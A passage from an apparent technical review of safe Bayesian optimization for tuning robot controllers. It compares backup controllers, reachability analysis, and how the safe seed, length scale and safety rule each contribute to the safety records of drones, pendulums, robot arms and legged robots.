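More recent work on safe exploration still leaves the engineer to choose the constraints. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) handles several safety constraints when tuning a vehicle's controller, but takes them as given. It also points out that earlier algorithms for several constraints need a norm bound for each one. Adding a constraint can close a gap like the one that led to the quadrotor crash, but it also gives the team another assumption to justify.

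Stenger and colleagues likewise treat the threshold as an input to safe Bayesian optimization. Other methods in their review make the threshold easier to choose but don't require every trial to be safe. For example, an algorithm can learn from trials that an operator or an automatic safety function aborts, or people can say which of two trials they prefer. There still seems to be no systematic way to choose a safety threshold before the first trial.

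A computer can check some constraints without moving the robot. Stenger and colleagues mention analytical stability requirements, which can be tested before each trial so that the algorithm never proposes a setting that fails them. Such a test needs a model of the robot and only protects against failures that the model can represent. For instance, the aggressive quadrotor settings could pass a test whose model leaves out measurement noise or delays.

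## Backup controllers, emergency stops and human supervision

A trial that begins badly can still end safely if software replaces the controller partway through, the machine's own electronics limit the damage, or a person presses a switch. Some backup controllers are part of a safety proof, which then covers trials that the GP could not certify in advance. Others rely on an assumption, for instance that the manufacturer's gains are safe. Stabilizers, power cut-offs and operators seldom appear in theorems, but they can lower a violation count just as effectively.

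### How GoSafe switches controllers

SafeOpt chooses parameters, runs the trial to its end and then records the result. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) also uses measurements of the robot's state taken during the trial. Its safe set contains pairs of a controller and a starting state from which that controller is safe. For a pendulum, one pair might be a gain of 0.4 and a tilt of five degrees.

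GoSafe begins with an ordinary SafeOpt search, always starting the robot from its normal position. When this search yields no new information, a second stage also varies the starting state. This stage still tests only pairs of starting state and controller from the safe set, and its trials show which states the robot can recover from, and with which controller.

In the third stage, GoSafe tries controllers from anywhere in the search box, including ones that may be unsafe. It starts each trial from a state in the safe set and keeps checking whether the robot has reached the border of that set. A state is on the border if GoSafe has identified a safe controller for it but none for at least one neighbouring state. At the border, GoSafe switches to a controller that it has classified as safe from there. It marks the trial as interrupted and repeats it only if the safe set later grows enough.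 If the robot finishes the trial without reaching the border, GoSafe adds the new controller to the safe set and returns to the first stage to search around it. GoSafe can therefore find safe gains that SafeOpt cannot reach because unsafe gains lie in between.

The safety proof reuses the SafeOpt theorem. Trials in the first two stages use pairs from the safe set, so the theorem covers them directly. In the third stage, switching counts as starting a new trial with a pair that is again in the safe set. The guarantee has the same premises as before, including a norm bound and a β computed from it. It also requires known limits on how steeply the functions change, and continuous measurement of the state. With gaps between measurements, the robot could cross the border unnoticed.

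### What kept the pendulum upright

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum. They tuned two gains, one for the rod's angle and one for the arm's, each between 0 and 1. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their resting values. The length scale for the gains was 0.01, so the search box was 100 length scales wide in each dimension. They set β to 3. Their formulas multiply the standard deviation by the square root of β, so the multiplier was about 1.7, unless 3 was the multiplier itself. The software received measurements 50 times a second, compared with the 1,000 typical in robotics.

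The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. In the third, most trials came too close to the border, so the software stopped them early and switched to the backup controller. The search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The team ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never fell.

Baumann and colleagues call most of the third-stage trials unsafe, but they point out that an interrupted trial would not necessarily have failed. It is therefore unclear how many falls the backup prevented. It probably prevented some, because a rival method without a backup had failures on the same pendulum.

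The theorem can't explain this record, since the team used a constant β. They also list several shortcuts, most of which reduce the number of trials without adding risk. Ending the second stage early, for example, leaves fewer states identified as recoverable, so the backup takes over sooner. The shortcut for intermittent measurements matters more for safety. GoSafe switches to the backup at a certain distance before the border, and the user has to choose that distance to suit the robot's speed and the measurement rate. If a falling pole's tilt doubles every 70 milliseconds, it grows by about 22 percent between measurements at 50 per second, but by only 1 percent at 1,000 per second.

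On the pendulum, this distance was large. The constrained quantity was the smallest distance to the 90-degree limits during a trial, and the software switched to the backup controller as soon as the GP's pessimistic estimate of that quantity fell below 1. If that estimate is in radians, like the limits, the threshold was about 57 degrees. A margin this large can compensate for both late measurements and a β that is too small.

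The second stage probably also helped. Its 100 trials started the pendulum from many different states, so they directly tested which states the controllers could recover from. Safety in the states between them still depended on the GP's predictions. Baumann and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a smaller margin or a shorter second stage, so we can't tell from the results how much the margin and the second stage each contributed.

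### Backups collected from safe trials

GoSafe's second stage is impractical for robots with more than about three state variables. GoSafeOpt, by Sukhija and colleagues, omits that stage and instead records the states the robot passes through in each safe trial, along with the controller in use. If a controller kept the robot safe from a given state onward, it can do so again from the same state, however the robot got there.

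During a trial outside the safe set, GoSafeOpt lets the robot continue only if its current state *x* is close enough to some recorded state *x*ₛ:

$$l(a_s)\ge L_x\big(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\big)$$

Here *l*(*a*ₛ) is the pessimistic value of the constraint for the recorded controller, *L*ₓ limits how steeply the constraint changes with the state, and Ξ limits how far the robot can move between two measurements. Suppose the state is position only, *L*ₓ is 1, and the hand moves at most 1 centimetre between measurements. If the GP's pessimistic estimate is that a recorded trial stayed at least 6 centimetres from a wall, that trial's controller can serve as a safe backup while the hand is within 5 centimetres of the recorded path. If no recorded state is close enough, the backup with the largest remaining margin takes over.

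The proof covers the time before and after a switch, as well as trials that end without one. If a trial ends without a switch, the new controller is safe, so GoSafeOpt may add it to the safe set. The proof works only for constraints on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A backup can steer a hand away from a wall, but it can't offer the same protection for a limit on a running total, such as the energy a motor uses, because it can't reduce the total already reached.

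On the real arm, one unsafe candidate drove the hand toward the wall until the backup turned it away. According to Sukhija and colleagues, the rare failures in simulation mentioned earlier, roughly four in 4,000 trials, occurred in the local stage. In that stage, GoSafeOpt tries only settings that the GP has classified as safe, and no backup monitors the trials. The trials that a backup did monitor stayed safe, even though the GP could not certify them.

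### A backup between trials

Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), which Holzapfel and colleagues tested on quadcopters in 2023, switches to its backup controller between trials. After each flight, it compares the measured score with the GP's prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ETSO treats the drone or its task as changed. It then discards the old data, flies the next trial with the backup gains, sets a new safety threshold relative to that flight's score, and starts exploring again.

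The backup gains came from the drone's firmware and also served as the safe seed. The search box allowed values from 0 to 10 for each of the four gains, which included many unstable combinations. The team lowered the theoretical threshold for detecting a change so that resets would come sooner, because a missed change can destroy a drone while a false alarm only uses some battery. Detection is hardest during exploration, because the algorithm picks settings where the GP is uncertain, and the threshold is widest there.

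ETSO's safety proof is short, but it assumes the hardest parts: that the backup stabilizes the drone after every possible change, that ETSO detects every change that matters, and that the controller in use when a change occurs keeps the drone safe through the first trial afterwards. The GP theorem covers only the periods between changes.

After the mid-run change described earlier, SafeOpt crashed in two of ten hardware runs, whether or not it was still exploring, while ETSO did not crash. The hardware result alone is suggestive at best, because if ETSO also had ten runs and a true crash rate of 20 percent, it would still have had an 11 percent chance of no crashes. The simulation is stronger evidence, since ETSO had no crashes there and the exploring SafeOpt crashed in every run.

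The crashes of the SafeOpt version that had stopped exploring also show a limit of ETSO. Both learn in the same way before the change, so they should be flying similar controllers when it happens. ETSO reacts only after a flight has been scored, so it could not have prevented a crash in the first flight after the change. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest combining ETSO with crash prevention like GoSafe's for systems where the assumption about the first trial may fail.

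### A safety controller computed from physics

A backup controller can also come from a model of the robot's motion. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) describes a quadrotor's vertical flight by its thrust, gravity and an unknown disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. Reachability analysis computes all combinations of height and speed from which a safety controller can keep the quadrotor between floor and ceiling, even if the disturbance always takes the worst value within an assumed bound. Any learning algorithm may fly the quadrotor inside this region, and the safety controller takes over at the edge.

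The assumed bound on the disturbance determines how early the safety controller starts braking. Suppose full thrust slows a falling drone by 5 metres per second squared, and the disturbance is assumed to be at most 1.5. The calculation then assumes a deceleration of only 3.5, so a drone falling at 3 metres per second has to start braking 1.29 metres above the floor. With a bound ten times smaller, the drone can wait until 0.93 metres. If it does and the real disturbance is 1.5 downward, it hits the floor at about 1.6 metres per second, even with the safety controller at full thrust.

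The GP estimates the disturbance from flight data so that the bound is no more cautious than necessary. Akametalu and colleagues set the bound at two standard deviations on either side of the GP's mean. Because the GP can be wrong, the software also compares each measured disturbance with the bound. If a measurement comes close to the bound, the software shrinks the region in which the learning algorithm may fly.

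In the first test, the drone followed a 60-second path that the team had designed to exceed the height limits. With a cautious initial bound on the disturbance, the safety controller took over at the edges of the computed region. On the next run, the bound came from the GP and was too optimistic in places. Five seconds into the flight, the measured disturbance approached the bound, and the safety controller began to intervene earlier. This happened several times, and the drone completed the run safely.

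The team then gave the drone a bound that was ten times smaller than the first and wrong everywhere. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground twice, even though it had a safety controller. With the check, the software detected the problem at once and made the drone retreat to the state it had calculated to be safest until it could compute a better model. This prevented collisions even though the theorem's conditions had already failed, so the guarantee no longer applied. Akametalu and colleagues describe the retreat as the system's best effort.

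*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) tested a later version of the method on a quadrotor. The drone started in mid-air with all the weights of its learning controller at zero, so it went into free fall. At the edge of the safe region, the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the drone came to hover a short distance above the floor. For a while the two controllers alternated rapidly. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller got the drone to climb toward its target. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target path, and the safety controller intervened only during steep descents toward a height of 0.1 metres.

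The GP contributed nothing to this flight, because the team had stopped updating the bound, switched off the online check and used a fixed bound of 1.5 metres per second squared. The drone stayed safe because of a simple physics model, the cautious bound and the safety controller. A separate on-board controller also kept it stable sideways, so the learning algorithm only had to control vertical motion.

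In a second flight, the GP was active and at first made the drone less safe. After ten seconds of data, its bound was too narrow, which made the computed safe region too large. The online check then repeatedly triggered the safety controller and kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the GP's bound improved and these interventions stopped. The team also used a fan to create a disturbance the drone had not experienced before. The drone retreated from the disturbed area when the check was running, but could hit the ground without it.

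Fisac and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for a version of the check that covers whole boundaries of the safe region. That version is slow to compute, so in flight they used a faster one that uses only the drone's current state. They call the faster version a "useful heuristic effort" and say it does not ensure safety globally. More recent work still combines learning with a backup, as in the race-car tests by Wendl and colleagues in 2026.

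### Protections built into the machine

Many of these robots also had a control layer that the learning algorithm couldn't change. The quadrotor that Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned received desired tilt angles, and its sealed on-board controller converted them into motor commands. A bad gain could therefore result in a dangerous tilt command, but it couldn't stop an individual rotor. On the small quadcopter, the algorithm tuned only the position gains, while an inner controller handled attitude. When Holzapfel and colleagues weakened that inner controller, drones crashed with gains that had been safe before, which shows that the lower layer had contributed to their safety.

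The SafeOpt theorem covers such layers only indirectly, by treating the whole machine, including its stabilizers, as one unknown function. A stabilizer that dampens the effect of a poor gain can make this function smoother, so a smaller norm bound may be enough. A protection that acts suddenly makes the robot safer, but it can also make the function less smooth and the theorem's assumptions harder to satisfy. For example, if an arm stops whenever its contact force exceeds a limit, two almost identical gains can give very different scores because one completes the movement and the other triggers the stop.

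Cutting the power does not make every robot safe. An arm with brakes may stop, but a drone falls, and the jumping robot that Marco and colleagues tuned crashed on landing when its motors shut down.

### What the papers disclose about stops and people

Fisac and colleagues describe how other teams protected their experiments with learning controllers. A pilot could take over an autonomous helicopter by remote control at any time, a car learned to slide on an empty test track, and an acrobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety net. Fisac and colleagues consider such measures mostly effective but hard to transfer to other settings, and they warn that handing control to a pilot is a common cause of accidents. A pilot can prevent a loss of control, while an empty track or a net only makes it less likely to cause harm.

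The papers on GP-based exploration say much less about such measures. The table shows what their main texts disclose.

| Experiment | Takeover by software | Layer below the tuned controller | Stops, tethers and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 2014 (Akametalu and colleagues) | during flight | not described | not mentioned |
| Quadrotor, 2015–16 (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | none described | sealed on-board controller | one run aborted after a crash |
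| Pendulum, 2021 (Baumann and colleagues) | during a trial | not described | not mentioned |
| Quadcopter, 2023 (Holzapfel and colleagues) | between trials | attitude controller | not mentioned |
| Robot arm, 2023 (Sukhija and colleagues) | during a trial | not described | not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" is no evidence either way. A team may have had nobody ready at an emergency stop, or it may have had someone there and thought it too routine to report.

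Berkenkamp and colleagues come closest to addressing human supervision when they write that experiments could run "continuously without interruptions or human interventions". They had just explained that each calculation took much less than a second on an ordinary laptop, so they seem to mean that nobody had to pause the experiment between trials. They don't say whether anyone was ready to stop the drone, and the claim can't apply to the run that the team aborted after the crash.

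The same paper's theorem for several flight speeds also covers an algorithm that asks a human expert whenever it doesn't know a safe setting. The guarantee depends on the expert being right, but the failure probability δ doesn't include the expert's mistakes. If an expert is wrong 2 percent of the time and the algorithm asks five times, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is almost 10 percent, far more than a typical δ of 1 percent.

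An operator's ability to prevent a failure during a trial depends on how fast it develops. At the rate assumed earlier, a pole tilts from 5 to 40 degrees in about a fifth of a second, too quickly for most people to react. A drone that loses thrust at 1.5 metres reaches the ground in 0.55 seconds. An operator has a better chance of stopping an oscillation that grows slowly. People can also prevent failures between trials by rejecting a proposed setting or ending a run that looks worrying, but a violation count alone doesn't show these decisions.

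### If the backup never failed

If a backup rescued every bad trial in time, the exploration rule would contribute nothing to safety during learning. Even a random search would have no violations, and neither β nor the norm bound would affect the number of violations.

The rule would still save time. If only a tenth of the search box is safe, the backup would have to interrupt about 27 of 30 random trials, and an interrupted trial gives little information about how well a controller performs. On the pendulum, Baumann and colleagues gave each interrupted trial a score of zero, regardless of how the controller had performed until then. Fisac and colleagues also report that the safety controller's constant interventions slowed learning at first, because the data no longer showed what the learning controller would have done. With the rule, most trials would use safe settings, so more of them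 would finish. The rule may also help after tuning, if the robot has to work without its backup.

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt had to explore before they could have such a backup, because they learn from safe trials which states the robot can recover from. Baumann and colleagues note that skipping the second stage would lead to many more interruptions. The reachability method doesn't need these trials, but it needs a physics model and a bound on the model's error. The 2014 drone hit the ground when that bound was wrong.

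If the backup sometimes fails, the exploration rule matters for safety again. Suppose the backup misses one unsafe trial in twenty. Over 100 trials, a rule that proposes unsafe settings 1 percent of the time would lead to 0.05 violations on average, and a random search in the box above would lead to 4.5. A team using the first rule would most likely report no violations, but readers could not tell from that whether the backup had ever been needed unless they also knew how often it took over.

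This calculation assumes that the backup is equally reliable with either rule. GoSafe uses the same GP to choose trials and to decide when to switch to the backup, so a length scale that is too long can lead to more unsafe trials and delay the switch. In the free-fall experiment, the safety controller relied on a fixed bound and a physics model, so it worked even though the learning controller began by dropping the drone.

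## What comparisons reveal about each ingredient

A robot's protections all act on the same trials, so one can hide the effect of another. If a backup prevented every failure, for example, the safety record would not show whether the exploration rule had helped. To find out how much one ingredient contributed, a team has to remove it and compare the results.

### Measuring an ingredient's share

An ingredient's share is the increase in the violation rate when a team removes that ingredient alone and keeps everything else the same. The shares of several ingredients need not add up to their joint effect, as these invented violation rates show:

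| | Poor seed | Good seed |
|---|---|---|
| No cautious rule | 60% | 30% |
| Cautious rule | 50% | 1% |

In the complete setup, 1 percent of trials are violations. Removing the rule raises this to 30 percent, an increase of 29 points, and replacing the good seed with a poor one raises it to 50 percent, an increase of 49 points. If each increase is taken as that ingredient's share, the shares total 78 points, but removing both ingredients raises the rate by only 59 points.

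The order in which the ingredients are added also matters. A team that started with neither and added the rule first would see the rate fall from 60 to 50 percent and might conclude that the rule is worth 10 points. If it added the rule last, it would measure 29. Both figures are correct, because the rule helps more when a good seed gives it time to detect falling scores. With a poor seed next to a cliff, the robot can go over the edge before the rule has learned anything. Averaging over both orders gives 19.5 points for the rule and 39.5 for the seed, which add up to the total reduction. For a team deciding whether to drop the rule from a finished system, the relevant figure is 29 points.

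Two ingredients can also duplicate each other. Suppose either a rule or a backup alone would cut the rate from 60 to 1 percent, and using both would also leave it at 1 percent. Each then has a share of zero, because removing either one would leave the rate unchanged, but removing both would return it to 60 percent.

### Rival algorithms on the same robot

Most published comparisons change the exploration rule. In 2021, Baumann and colleagues compared GoSafe with constrained expected improvement on the Furuta pendulum. Constrained expected improvement picks the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, giving less weight to settings that its GP predicts are likely to violate the constraint. It can still try such a setting if the possible gain is large enough. In two runs, it needed 28 and 18 trials to find its best controllers and failed 10 and 7 times along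 the way, while the pole never dropped with GoSafe.

Luck can't explain this difference. The rival failed in 37 percent of its trials overall, and at that rate the chance of completing GoSafe's first stage, which consists of 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials, without a failure is about one in 10,000. The backup can't explain the difference in this stage either, because by design it doesn't intervene there.

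However, the team had also given the rival a length scale of 0.1 instead of GoSafe's 0.01 so that it would explore faster. The comparison therefore changed both the rule and the length scale. With the longer length scale, SafeOpt's own first steps would have been about ten times as long, so the shorter length scale may partly explain its clean record.

The length scale's effect on the rival is harder to determine. With the shorter one, each failure would have provided information about only a hundredth of the area in the two-gain search box. If the rival's prior mean was at the safety threshold, as in the paper's formulas, it would also have given every distant setting about an even chance of being safe. It might then have failed even more often. Running both algorithms with both length scales would have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the length scale.

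In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with the same rival algorithm in a simulation of their robot arm. The arm had to follow a path, and the algorithms tuned four parameters, one of which set how fast the arm advanced. Over twenty runs of 200 trials each, the rival algorithm found controllers about as good as GoSafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials, while the rival algorithm had more than 15 on average, or at least 7.5 percent of trials if this is the average per run.

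SafeOptSwarm, which has no backup, had no unsafe trials on this task either. The backup may still have contributed to GoSafeOpt's safety, because SafeOptSwarm skips the risky trials for which GoSafeOpt needs a backup. To measure that contribution, the team would have had to let GoSafeOpt make those trials with the backup switched off, which would have been harmless in a simulation.

GoSafeOpt's rare failures, in about 0.1 percent of trials, occurred in the other simulated task, where the arm had to reach a target position. SafeOpt had no failures there. The search box contained two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the one containing its seed and could barely improve on the seed, while GoSafeOpt also found the upper region. GoSafeOpt's failures came in its local stage, which works like SafeOpt, so Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have behaved similarly if it had started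 in the upper region. In that case, changing only the seed would have changed SafeOpt's safety record on the same robot. Sukhija and colleagues don't report running this test, which would have directly measured how much the seed contributed to safety. They also say that a larger β could prevent all the failures but would affect how quickly the algorithm converges.

The cleanest comparison of rules comes from the simulated quadruped of Widmer and colleagues. All the algorithms began with safe, roughly hand-tuned gains. The simulation disturbed every joint to imitate the difference between a model and a real robot, for example by reducing the torque in each leg to 73 or 90 percent of the commanded value. GP-UCB always tries the setting with the highest optimistic score and ignores the safety constraint. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, it violated the constraint in 4.7 percent of trials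 for the trot and 8 percent for the crawl. SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt had no violations for either gait, so the difference in this simulation came from their safety rule.

More than nine in ten trials were safe without the rule. One likely reason is that the score and the constraint measured similar things. The score penalized errors in joint angles and speeds, and the constraint limited the errors in joint angles, so pursuing a high score alone also favored settings that avoided violations. On the quadrotor that crashed in 2016, aggressive settings tended to score well, so the score gave no such protection. A safety rule probably contributes more to safety on such tasks.

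These shares may not apply to the real quadruped. The length scales for the gains were 0.1 and 0.05 in simulation but 0.3 on the hardware. If the team scaled the gains in the same way, the real robot's GP extrapolated safety three to six times as far. Widmer and colleagues report hardware trials only for their version of GoSafeOpt, so the violation rate of unconstrained search on the real robot is unknown.

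The 2015 quadrotor experiment also lacks a reported test of ordinary Bayesian optimization. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote that this method would have started with unstable gains. Their prediction is credible because anyone can compute the algorithm's first choice before the drone takes off, but we can't tell from it how many of the next 29 trials would have failed.

### Replacing the Gaussian process

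Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replaced the GP itself. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, starts from a safe seed and chooses among maximizers and expanders just as SafeOpt does. But it predicts a setting's score with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which is a weighted average of the results from all trials within a distance λ. When the total weight κ of these trials is at most 1, the error of the average is at most

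$$e_n(a)=L\lambda+\frac{2\sigma}{\kappa_n(a)}\sqrt{\ln\frac{\sqrt{2}\,D}{\delta}}$$

where *L* is a limit on the function's slope, σ the noise limit and *D* the number of settings in the search box. The first term covers how much the true score can change within the distance λ, and the second covers the noise, which matters less as nearby trials accumulate. If there are no trials within that distance, the error bound is infinite. The algorithm then uses the slope limit to decide how far safety extends from a setting.

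In the example of the invented one-gain robot, let *L* = 10, λ = 0.02, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The box has 101 settings, so after one trial at the seed the error bound is 0.2 + 0.62 = 0.82. The seed's score of 1.5 could therefore be as low as 0.68, which certifies all gains within 0.068 of the seed, so the first safe set runs from 0.34 to 0.46. This set is smaller than the GP's set with β = 2, which had no guarantee, but larger than the set of five gains that remained when β was large enough to cover the norm bound.

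CoLSafe's own theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a run is safe. It assumes a safe seed, known noise and a valid slope limit, but no norm bound. In effect, CoLSafe takes LoSBO's idea of basing safety on a slope limit and applies it to real hardware.

CoLSafe's hardware test used the same arm type, constraint function and range for the three stiffness gains as the GoSafeOpt experiment. But it started from a better seed, the manufacturer's own controller, with all gains at 1.0 instead of 0.6. CoLSafe had no failures in simulation or on the arm, and it improved the real arm's score faster than SafeOpt did.

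In simulation, CoLSafe stopped expanding its safe set by trial 60. SafeOpt's set kept growing and eventually became larger, but by the end SafeOpt needed about an hour to choose a trial, compared with 12.3 seconds for CoLSafe.

This arm therefore didn't need a GP to stay safe. It is less clear whether it needed a cautious rule at all. The search started from a commercial controller, and its range extended only 20 percent above that controller's settings, though it went down to zero stiffness. A random search over the same range would have shown how much of it was dangerous, but the paper compares CoLSafe only with SafeOpt. Baumann and colleagues tested different kernels and values of λ in simulation, but reported their effects on performance, not safety. They also give no derivation for their slope limit of 1.75, so the safe results don't show that CoLSafe's guarantee applied.

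### Learning without a GP guarantee

Some legged robots have learned on hardware using a GP with no safety theorem, or without a GP at all. Their records show how well engineering alone can keep a robot safe.

In *Scaffolded Learning of In-place Trotting Gait for a Quadruped Robot*, Zhai, Li and Rosendo (2021) relied on two ropes to support a 2.1-kilogram robot while ordinary Bayesian optimization tuned its trot on the spot. A strain gauge measured how much weight the ropes carried, and the score rewarded the robot for carrying more of its own weight. The algorithm searched five parameters without a safety constraint.

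Zhai and colleagues ran 60 trials with each of two rope arrangements. In one, they held the robot 39 centimetres above the ground for 50 trials and then lowered it to 32.5. In the other, they started at 47.5 centimetres and lowered it in steps to the same final height. The robot stayed intact throughout. They don't count falls, since the ropes were there to stop the robot from collapsing onto the floor. They mention that in undocumented attempts without support, learning never lasted more than two seconds. If so, the robot stayed intact almost entirely because of the ropes.

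Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, relied mainly on a simulator to tune Cassie, a person-sized two-legged robot. The algorithm started from random gains and ran about 8,000 simulated trials. It then ran only 30 trials on the real robot, ten at each of three walking heights, to learn corrections to the simulated gains. In these trials the robot stepped in place, which is gentler than walking at speed. The team reports that the controller never produced "extreme unstable gaits", but doesn't give the number of falls.

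This experiment did use a GP for safety. The simulator showed at which speeds and heights the robot stayed stable, and a GP predicted the probability that new gains would keep the real robot within that range. The algorithm accepted only gains for which this probability was high enough. Yang and colleagues call this a safety guarantee, but they don't prove a theorem that covers the trials.

The method used on the biped is closely related to the competing method that failed in 37 percent of its trials on the pendulum. Both search for expected improvement and use a GP to estimate the probability of meeting the constraint. The biped apparently did much better, perhaps because it started with better gains. But the robots, tasks and definitions of failure also differed, so the two experiments can't show how much the starting gains helped.

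A third team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), used no GP. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, they trained a neural network on a Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram quadruped. A recovery controller they had tuned in simulation took over whenever the robot came close to falling, for example when it tilted by more than 15 degrees or moved sideways faster than half a metre per second.

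The robot learned an energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait in 29 minutes, both without a fall. It fell fewer than five times during 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. For the energy-saving gait, the recovery controller was active for about 20 percent of the steps at the start and almost none at the end. In the balancing task, its share fell only from about 82.5 to 67.5 percent, so the network controlled the robot less than half the time.

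The team left most of the rival methods out of the hardware test because they couldn't complete even ten attempts without falling. This suggests that the recovery controller played a large part in preventing falls, although the team gives no fall rate without it. The fall count also excludes an earlier phase in which the team ran random behaviour on the real robot and adjusted the takeover limits until they prevented falls.

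In simulation, the same team did what the GP experiments mostly lack and changed one setting at a time. Once the recovery controller is active, a physics model predicts whether the network would soon get into trouble again, and the network regains control only if the prediction is clear. The team varied how far ahead the model looked during catwalk training:

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Falls | Uses of the recovery controller | Reward |
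|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Looking further ahead prevented well over half the falls and reduced the reward only slightly. In a separate test, the team halved the sideways speed and roll rate at which the recovery controller took over. This reduced falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half. An experimenter can use these figures to decide which setting to change first, and a single hardware run without falls could not have provided them.

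The falls of these robots aren't directly comparable with violations in GP experiments, which can be harmless.

### What zero violations can show

Most hardware experiments had no unsafe rival and simply report that nothing went wrong. If each trial has the same probability *p* of a violation, independently of the others, then *n* trials are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

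$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For the 30 trials of the 2015 quadrotor, the limit is 9.5 percent, so a method that causes a violation in one trial out of eleven is still compatible with that record. For the 150 trials on the GoSafeOpt arm, the limit is 2.0 percent.

Even a 2.0 percent chance of a violation per trial is high for a robot that must not fail, because it allows a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 50 trials. Counting the arm's three runs as three observations gives the same 63 percent, so three clean runs can't rule out a method that fails in most runs.

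The trials were not independent, either, because SafeOpt chooses each setting based on earlier results. Thirty trials in a small area test the model less thoroughly than thirty spread across the search box. The arm's three runs also shared a seed and kernel settings, so a mistake in those settings would have affected all three. If violations tend to cluster in a few bad runs, the true rate per trial could be well above 2.0 percent.

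The safety theorem bounds the probability of a failure anywhere in a run, so testing that bound requires many runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of runs contain a violation, a team would need 59 runs with no violations. For 1 percent, it would need 299. None of the hardware experiments described so far had close to either number of runs.

We also need to know what would have happened without an ingredient before we can give it much credit for a clean record. On the simulated quadruped, unconstrained search violated the constraint in 4.7 percent of trot trials. If trials were independent, 30 of them would all be safe about 24 percent of the time. A perfect safety rule would make that record only about four times as likely, so the record would be weak evidence for the rule. On the pendulum, the rival method failed in 37 percent of trials. Under the same assumption,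 30 safe trials in a row would happen by chance about once in a million attempts, so they would be overwhelming evidence for the rule.

### The missing experiment

A few hardware tests have each removed a single protection. Akametalu and colleagues switched off the online check of their drone's model, and Holzapfel and colleagues flew SafeOpt with and without a way to detect changes and return to a backup. None of the experiments described here separately tests the safe seed, the length scale and the GP's safety rule in this way on one real robot.

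Such an experiment would use the same robot, constraint, search box and trial length throughout. The team would fix all settings before the first counted trial and then compare the complete setup with versions that differ in one respect:

| Version | What changes | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | settings come from anywhere in the box | how dangerous the box is |
| Random small steps | the search moves away from the seed as slowly as SafeOpt but ignores the scores | whether small steps are enough |
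| Seed near the limit | the starting controller is safe, but only just | the seed's share |
| Longer length scale | the GP assumes that safety extends further | the share of cautious kernel settings |
| No backup | every trial runs to its end | the backup's share |

SafeOpt uses the scores and also stays close to settings it has tried, so comparing it with random search doesn't separate the two effects. Random small steps are an especially useful comparison because they also stay close but ignore the scores. If they were just as safe, the robot's safety record would be due to slow movement away from a good seed, and the GP's predictions would have added little.

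Changing one ingredient at a time would still miss ingredients that duplicate each other, so the team should also test some combinations. Testing two seeds, each with and without the safety rule, would give four conditions, like those in the invented table. Suppose 5 percent of runs contain a violation in one condition and 30 percent in another. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would take about 35 runs per condition. At 30 trials per run, the four conditions would take 4,200 trials, or 70 hours if each trial lasts one minute.

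The robot would have to survive many failures. The Furuta pendulum is a good candidate because it survived 17 failures with the rival algorithm, although Baumann and colleagues warn that these would have severely damaged a more fragile robot. For a legged robot, the team could use ropes to catch it and a strain gauge to record each catch. The ropes would need enough slack. Zhai and colleagues noticed that even at the lowest height, their robot found ways to pull against the ropes when it was about to collapse, which meant the algorithm was partly tuning a robot with ropes attached.

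This kind of test is hardly possible on expensive machines. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a precision positioning system like those used to make semiconductors, where even one trial with excessive vibration is unacceptable. The paper compares its safe algorithm with a constrained alternative on an artificial benchmark, but with the built-in automatic tuner on the real machine. The algorithm also measures each setting several times to estimate how much its results vary. Repeated measurements would also help an experiment on how much each ingredient contributes to safety, because a single violation can't show whether the algorithm chose a bad setting or an acceptable one had an unlucky trial.

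Even this experiment could not measure how much the guarantee itself contributes to safety. A team can remove a backup or change a length scale, but it can't tell on a real robot whether the guarantee applies. Comparing β = 2 with a much larger value would measure only the effect of extra caution. An experimenter can control whether the guarantee applies only by using artificial functions with a known norm, like those that Fiedler and colleagues used in 2024.

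## Arguments about the practical value of the theory

A sceptic could use the experiments described so far to argue that the safety theorems have little practical value. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody showed that the theorems' conditions held on the robots.
2. The robots stayed safe anyway.
3. Safe seeds, prior knowledge, well-chosen constraints and backups can account for this.
4. A guarantee that is not in force, because some condition fails, adds nothing in practice.

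Fiedler and colleagues supplied much of the evidence for the first premise in 2024, but they don't accept the conclusion, since their own remedy includes another safety theorem.

### Unproven conditions can still hold

The sceptic argues from what anyone has shown about the guarantee's conditions to a conclusion about whether the guarantee applied. To reach that conclusion, the sceptic also has to claim that the conditions actually failed.

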